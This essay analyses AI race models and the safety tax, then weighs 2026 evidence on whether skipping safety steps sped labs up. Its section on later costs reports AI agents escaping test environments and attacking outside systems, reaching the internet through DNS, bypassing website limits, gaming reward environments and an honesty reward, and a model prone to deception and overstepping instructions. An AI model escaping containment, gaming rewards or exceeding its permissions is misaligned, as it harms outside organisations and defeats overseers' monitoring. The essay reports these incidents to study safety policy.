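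An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to a firm, doom is worth −200 to it whoever causes it, and the risk of doom is 40%. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. But if four rivals will build AGI anyway, at the same risk, staying out is worth −80. A firm that enters with a one-in-five chance of winning can expect −68, so it does better by entering. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, and finds that a worse potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms race at an expected loss.

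In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical market size, because firms can then increase both safety and speed, but more dangerous if the number is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in an industry with few firms. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can produce very high safety, because that competitor can be careful and still win.

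The Chicago researchers also expect rivals to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals slow down only part of the way when one lab holds back, and can even speed up if the prize for winning is small.

### A safety tax that changes over time

In both models, a firm makes one choice about safety. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) instead asks how much safety a technology needs at each level of capability. Some safety problems are "once-and-done", like finding fire-resistant materials that also work for much larger buildings. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where each advance opens new ways to attack. The safety tax is total investment in safety as a percentage of total investment in capability.

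Suppose a technology needs $1 billion of safety work by the time developers have spent $10 billion on capability, $30 billion by the time they have spent $100 billion, and $50 billion by the time they have spent $1 trillion. The required tax is 10%, then 30%, then 5%. Developers who always paid 10% would be safe at first, $20 billion short in the middle, and well protected at the end.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the safety tax to start low, because AI about as clever as people would have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. The tax probably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, then falls as researchers find ways to build systems that need less supervision. The required tax would also rise if AI automates capabilities research first, and fall if it automates safety research first. Cotton-Barratt offers this as a rough picture and isn't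 very confident in it.

### One quantity, one price

Each account includes one kind of safety and one kind of tradeoff. Safety lowers a team's score in *Racing to the Precipice*, uses resources in the Chicago model, and takes money or researchers' time in Cotton-Barratt's account. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that safety may not be a single quantity and that the order of the work can matter.

The Chicago model fits parallel research that competes with capabilities work for chips and staff. It fits a fixed waiting period poorly, because waiting takes time but few resources. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so firms lose only the time they spend pausing for it to catch up.

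Gan comes closer to separating the two, with one variable for the share of compute spent on safety and another for months of delay. But labs in the model choose only how fast to go. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by putting 75% of their compute into capabilities research instead of 50%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen further if the labs hadn't sped up.

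*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* has no formal model, but it describes how different alignment taxes matter in different uses of AI. A 10% loss of performance might be too much for a product in a competitive market, whereas a hundredfold loss could be acceptable in an AI system that only does alignment research. Delay would still matter for that system, because alignment has to keep up with capabilities.

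### Splitting safety in two

The 2013 model uses a single rate for how much safety work slows a lab, so it doesn't distinguish work that must finish before release, such as final testing, from research done in parallel with development. A hypothetical extension separates the two and assumes that each removes half of the risk. As in the original, a lab that does all the safety work is completely safe, and a lab that does none causes a disaster if it wins the race.

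The gate takes 14 days. The research uses 5% of the compute for capabilities research, which adds about three days to a 100-day project if α, the weight of compute in research speed, is 0.6. A lab's finishing date is then:

finish = date without safety work + 14 × share of gate kept + 3 × share of research kept

Suppose a lab is ten days behind its only rival when both do all their safety work. Dropping the research would still leave it seven days behind, but dropping the gate would put it four days ahead. A lab that cares only about winning therefore drops the gate first, even though the research removes just as much risk. If the rival then drops its own gate, it regains its ten-day lead and wins as it would have before, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

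The 2013 equilibrium can be recalculated with these prices. Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, e = 1, and differences in capability are worth up to 20 days, so μ = 20. A lab now drops a part of its safety work if:

s × e × days per unit of safety ÷ μ > 1 ÷ n

The gate delays a lab by 14 days and adds half a unit of safety, which works out to 28 days per unit. The research delays it by 6 days per unit. When both labs do only the research, s is 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.7 for the gate, above the limit of 0.5, so neither lab brings the gate back. It is 0.15 for the research, so both labs keep the research. The next table compares this with a version in which all safety work causes the same delay of 17 days per unit.

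| Number of labs | Disaster risk with a single price | Disaster risk with two prices | What labs keep with two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 50% | All the research, no gate |
| 5 | 76% | 50% | All the research, no gate |
| 10 | 88% | 67% | Two-thirds of the research, no gate |

Assuming the same delay for all safety work underestimates the risk in a race between two labs, because it averages a slow safety gate with research that adds little delay, but it overestimates the risk with more labs. When the gate and the research have separate delays, the risk stays the same from two labs to six, because two labs are already enough for the gate to be dropped, and the research takes too little time to be worth cutting.

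### When the research goes first

Suppose that each lab also needs to run a customer pilot, which can start only when the model is finished and runs alongside the gate. If the pilot takes 16 days, the gate has two days of float, and dropping the gate saves no time. Dropping the research still saves three days, because the model is finished and the pilot starts that much earlier. Once the pilot takes more than 11 days, the gate's drag is less than three days, so a lab in a hurry drops the research first instead of the gate, even if the gate still causes some delay.

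In these models, the race ends when someone builds the AI, not when they sell it. A test that delays only the public release therefore doesn't reduce a lab's chance of winning.

A shortage of compute can also reverse the order. Suppose a lab gets a quarter of the chips it expected, its safety research still needs the same number, and compute is the only thing limiting capabilities research. The safety research now takes 20% of the chips, so capabilities work that would take 100 days with all of them takes 125. Dropping the research would save 25 days, compared with 14 for dropping the gate. If the lab could instead use chips that were serving customers, as in Gan's study of a single lab, the research would not delay capabilities work, so the lab would have no reason to drop it.

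Here are the results for five labs that all face the same conditions:

| Invented case | Days for the gate | Days for the research | What labs keep | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 14 | 3 | All the research, no gate | 50% |
| Gate has float | 0 | 3 | The whole gate, a third of the research | 33% |
| Compute is scarce | 14 | 25 | Four days of the gate, no research | 86% |

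### Which conclusions survive

In the extension, adding rivals or increasing the enmity between them still makes the race more dangerous, or at least no safer. Danger also rises with the number of labs in Gan's race model, which has no gates. The probability of catastrophe in that model is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

A less careful lab is not necessarily a faster one. If one lab drops the gate and an otherwise identical lab drops the research, they are equally dangerous but finish 11 days apart. If the gate has float, meaning it could take longer without delaying the finish, dropping it makes a lab more dangerous but no faster.

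Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little to change how much a team gains by skimping on safety, since this depends largely on the technology. If each safety measure has its own effect on speed, the gain also depends on the schedule. If two labs each did ten of the 14 days of testing on an earlier checkpoint, the gate would delay them by only four days. Both would then keep it, and the disaster risk would fall from 50% to zero, assuming the early tests were as good as late ones.

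The Chicago result about racing at an expected loss also still holds, because it depends on a catastrophe harming everyone, not on how labs divide their safety work. The results about resources apply mainly to safety research. Extra chips let labs finish that research in fewer days but can't shorten a fixed waiting period. A cap on a lab's total compute makes the research take longer, so it could lead labs to cut safety research before they cut their gates, unless the rule reserved some chips for safety.

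Cotton-Barratt's point that the safety tax can change is still a useful warning that the amount of safety work needed can rise suddenly. But a lab can't always meet a greater need by spending more money. If the extra work is a series of tests that must run one after another on a finished model, it adds days to the schedule.

Those days are more tempting the more a small lead improves a lab's chance of winning. In the extension, as in the original, finishing a day early is enough to win. In Gan's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, skipping a 14-day gate would raise one of three equal labs' chances of winning only from 33.3% to 34.1%, and skipping three days of research would raise them only to 33.5%. Even so, a month's delay has to remove 33 times as much hazard to be worthwhile for a racing lab as it would under a common rule,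 mainly because the delay gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

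## Has skipping safety steps put any lab ahead?

No public evidence shows a lab taking a lasting lead by skipping safety steps. The labs with the strongest models also have the best safety ratings, and in 2026 some training stopped for weeks because of problems that earlier checks had missed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because outsiders rarely hear about shortcuts that worked.

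### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. By this measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. Neither average covers xAI or Meta separately.

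Other measures make the Chinese gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance*, 2026), but that percentage doesn't convert into months. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi-K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for only 20 days. But Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, and companies tend to pick ones that suit them.

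Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic and OpenAI have been launching their main models much closer together than that:

| Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 | Days between the launches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April (selected partners) | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | GPT-5.6, 26 June (limited release) | 17 |
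| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September (date of its system card) | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 2 |

Anthropic released the models in its column 63 and 84 days apart, and OpenAI released those in its column 64 and 69 days apart. Anthropic also released smaller upgrades in between, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

The next table compares these gaps with the longest delays that some safety steps could have caused. The real delays were probably shorter, since other launch work may have been unfinished too.

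| Safety step | Maximum delay | Share of a four-month gap | Share of a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 | 8 days | 7% | 4% |
| METR's tests of GPT-5 | 23 days | 19% | 11% |
| New safeguards for GPT-6 Astra | 28 days | 23% | 13% |
| Safeguards for the general release of a Mythos-class model | 63 days | 52% | 30% |

A developer four months behind would still be more than three months behind after skipping outside tests like METR's. Between the two leaders, saving that much time could change which one launches first. Without its extra work on safeguards, OpenAI might have released Astra almost four weeks before Fable 5.1 instead of two days after it.

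The gain also doesn't grow with each model. A lab that skips a 14-day test before every release puts each model out 14 days early. The second model would be 28 days early only if work on it had been waiting for the first release, and most of that work doesn't wait, because researchers can usually use a model before the public can.

Saving a week gains a lab very little capability. The four-month, eight-point gap implies that the frontier moves about two ECI points a month, or half a point a week. Epoch compares eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, a pace of about 0.2 points a week.

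### Do the less careful labs lead?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is the most recent broad comparison of safety practice. Its reviewers graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for existential risks, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

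Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls OpenAI and Anthropic the two leading labs, and they also have the two highest safety scores. If skipping safety work reliably put labs ahead, some of the lowest-scoring companies should be leading instead.

It doesn't follow that safety work made them faster, because they also have far more money, and a rich lab can afford both more chips and more safety staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is one of the nine companies in the index. If Z.ai gained a few weeks by testing less, a difference in spending that large would hide the gain.

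A lab's age matters too, because older labs have had longer to build both models and safety teams. The three companies that failed were all founded in 2023, whereas OpenAI dates from 2015, DeepMind from 2010 and Anthropic from 2021. xAI has had plenty of chips, about 100,000 of them in Memphis by one estimate, and it quickly got close to much older rivals. Thin safety work may have helped, but building its data centre in 122 days probably saved far more time than skipping a fortnight of tests would have.

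Skipping safety steps could also help or hurt a lab by changing who works there, though this effect is harder to measure. Experienced researchers make a lab faster, and some of them choose a lab because they like its approach to safety.

Followers can also copy leaders through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This lets a lab with few chips and little safety work stay a few months behind, once someone else has found out what works. It also means the leader loses less by delaying a release, because followers can't distil a model they can't use. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, it delayed both its own sales and anyone who wanted to copy the model.

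The index also doesn't measure calendar time. A company can lose marks for poor governance or for publishing too little, neither of which saves it many days. OpenAI scored best on risk assessment, the category closest to pre-release testing, although Anthropic came first overall. The nine companies in the index don't include Moonshot, the developer of Kimi-K3.

Written promises also don't show how much time a lab gives up. In July, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But over the following months, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run.

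The comparison covers only nine companies, which differ in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of skipping a test. It does suggest that careless labs are unlikely to gain enough speed to overtake better-funded rivals. It can't rule out that the careless labs would be a few weeks further behind if they had tested more. Following one lab before and after it changed its process would be a better comparison because it would remove differences in age and history between labs. Even then, the lab's compute and staff would have grown in the meantime.

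Counting releases wouldn't show whether skipping safety steps put a lab ahead. A lab can split one improvement into three small releases and appear to be moving faster, or offer a model to selected customers weeks before everyone else.

### Problems that cost time later

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the clearest case of missed problems holding up research. On 20 July it discovered that thousands of its AI agents had found a way out of their test environment and that hundreds had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its main reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't monitored all the other training and testing in which models used tools.

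OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems. The company wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

The repairs did not fully block internet access. On 20 September, an agent that should have had none found that it could reach a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that looks up website addresses. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, as Kahn reported on 26 September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). On 23 October it announced that training had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The second pause therefore lasted about four weeks, and the two together about six.

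OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If every research chip had been doing such work, full monitoring would have left 83% of the compute for research. With α, the weight of compute in the earlier formula, set to 0.6, a year's research would then have taken about 42 days longer. OpenAI saved less time than this by not monitoring everything earlier, because it already monitored the runs it considered riskiest and used much of its compute for other things.

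So at most, a year of incomplete monitoring saved OpenAI about as much time as the two pauses took within three months. This comparison is rough because some research continued during the pauses, and better monitoring might not have prevented the escapes. The second escape happened after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring.

Anthropic's rework is easier to trace to a particular check. Labs do reinforcement learning in "environments", which are tasks with automatic scoring. If a model can get a high score by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking.

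In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults and kept each of those out of training until someone had fixed it. The freeze applied to changes to the environments, not to training, so it didn't delay a model by a month. Anthropic hasn't made public how much time it had saved by letting vetting fall behind.

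An experiment supports Anthropic's view that bad environments lead to worse problems later. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The effect is probably weaker in real training, which mixes faulty environments with many sound ones.

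Finding a fault early greatly reduces the delay it causes. In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to an earlier checkpoint, fixed the environments and lost three days of training.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model did poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task. It "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The tests caught the problem before launch, so this isn't a case of a skipped safety step backfiring. But a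 check that caught the problem earlier in training might have saved the release.

The other cases have fewer dates:

| Case | Time saved beforehand | Time lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Whatever a test for flattery would have taken; not public | OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days; time spent on repairs not public |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model, 2026 | Not public; existing tests missed the behaviour | A pause in staff access, length not public |
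| Anthropic's tests on live websites, October 2026 | Not public | Internal tests lost live internet access; days lost not public |

The internal model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by working alone for very long periods. Because OpenAI had limited and monitored its use, staff could stop it, write new tests based on what they had seen and then restore access.

The October case followed a similar gap in checking. Anthropic had already acknowledged that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) then reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, and that Anthropic had cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Tests that need the web must now wait or use a simulated one, which could delay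 a later model if its sign-off depends on those tests.

The 19 days Fable 5 spent offline don't belong in this list, because the immediate cause was the government's export controls and it isn't clear that the safeguards were at fault. Anthropic says the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

### The shortcuts nobody sees

A list of failures overstates how much time labs lose by skipping safety steps. Newspapers report it when OpenAI pauses training, but a lab that skips a test that would have found nothing launches earlier and leaves no failure to report. GPT-5.5 may be an example, since OpenAI released it before AISI could properly test the final safeguards. If those safeguards worked, OpenAI saved the time another round of testing would have taken.

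In calendar time alone, skipping a step pays if:

chance that skipping causes a delay < days saved ÷ days lost if it does

Suppose a test takes 14 days and missing a serious fault leads to 42 days of pauses. Skipping the test saves time on average as long as the chance of missing such a fault is below one in three. If labs skipped it before ten releases and one went wrong, they would save 140 days of testing and lose 42 to pauses, but the public would hear only about the pauses.

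This calculation leaves out the failure's effects on everyone outside the lab. Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations had to deal with the consequences but did not benefit from the time saved.

Parrack, who wrote the analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release together set OpenAI back "weeks to months". He suggests that a steadier pace might therefore delay a lab little or not at all overall. That is plausible if going slower gives staff time to find faults earlier, as Anthropic did in February. Slowing down wouldn't help much if they spent the extra time on something else, and OpenAI's first two-week pause didn't prevent a second escape.

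### What a saved week is worth against China

Parrack's main argument is about the national lead. He accepts that American labs are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones in research, but thinks this matters less than the American advantage in compute, which he puts at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the US 77% of compute and China 12%, or about six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and growing.

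Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so he expects the American lab's research to run about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally good models. This implies an α of about 0.5, which is also the value Gan assumes.

At that ratio, an American lab that stopped all research for a week could restore its lead over its Chinese rival about eight days after restarting. The rival would gain a week during the pause, and the American lab would then pull ahead by 0.9 weeks' worth of Chinese research every week. The lab could also slow down instead of stopping. If it used twice its rival's research compute instead of 3.5 times, it would still move about 1.4 times as fast and would free over 40% of its research chips for safety, security or customers.

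Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If the two countries had equally capable AI, the US could still put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. An extra week's lead in research adds little to that advantage, and the lead may not last if Chinese spies can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it. Parrack argues that slower development would give American labs time to improve their security.

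One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its chips in a single lab while American companies keep competing with each other. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this concern, arguing that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one lab to match the Americans, and that it probably has enough to equal the largest current training runs. At a nine-to-one American advantage in compute, an American lab would need 11% of the American total to match everything China has. CSIS also expects the largest runs to need millions of chips by 2030, which would make pooling less effective unless China obtained many more.

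Another objection is that American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, could fail while the US was going slowly. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the whole calculation depends on the compute ratio. If a Chinese lab had as many chips as an American one, an American lab that paused for a week couldn't make up the lost time through faster research.

The US might also lose its lead by accident. Outsiders can test only the models that Chinese companies release, and those companies could be using better ones internally. The gaps Epoch has measured range from four to 14 months, so giving up three months could leave American labs with a lead of anywhere from one to 11 months.
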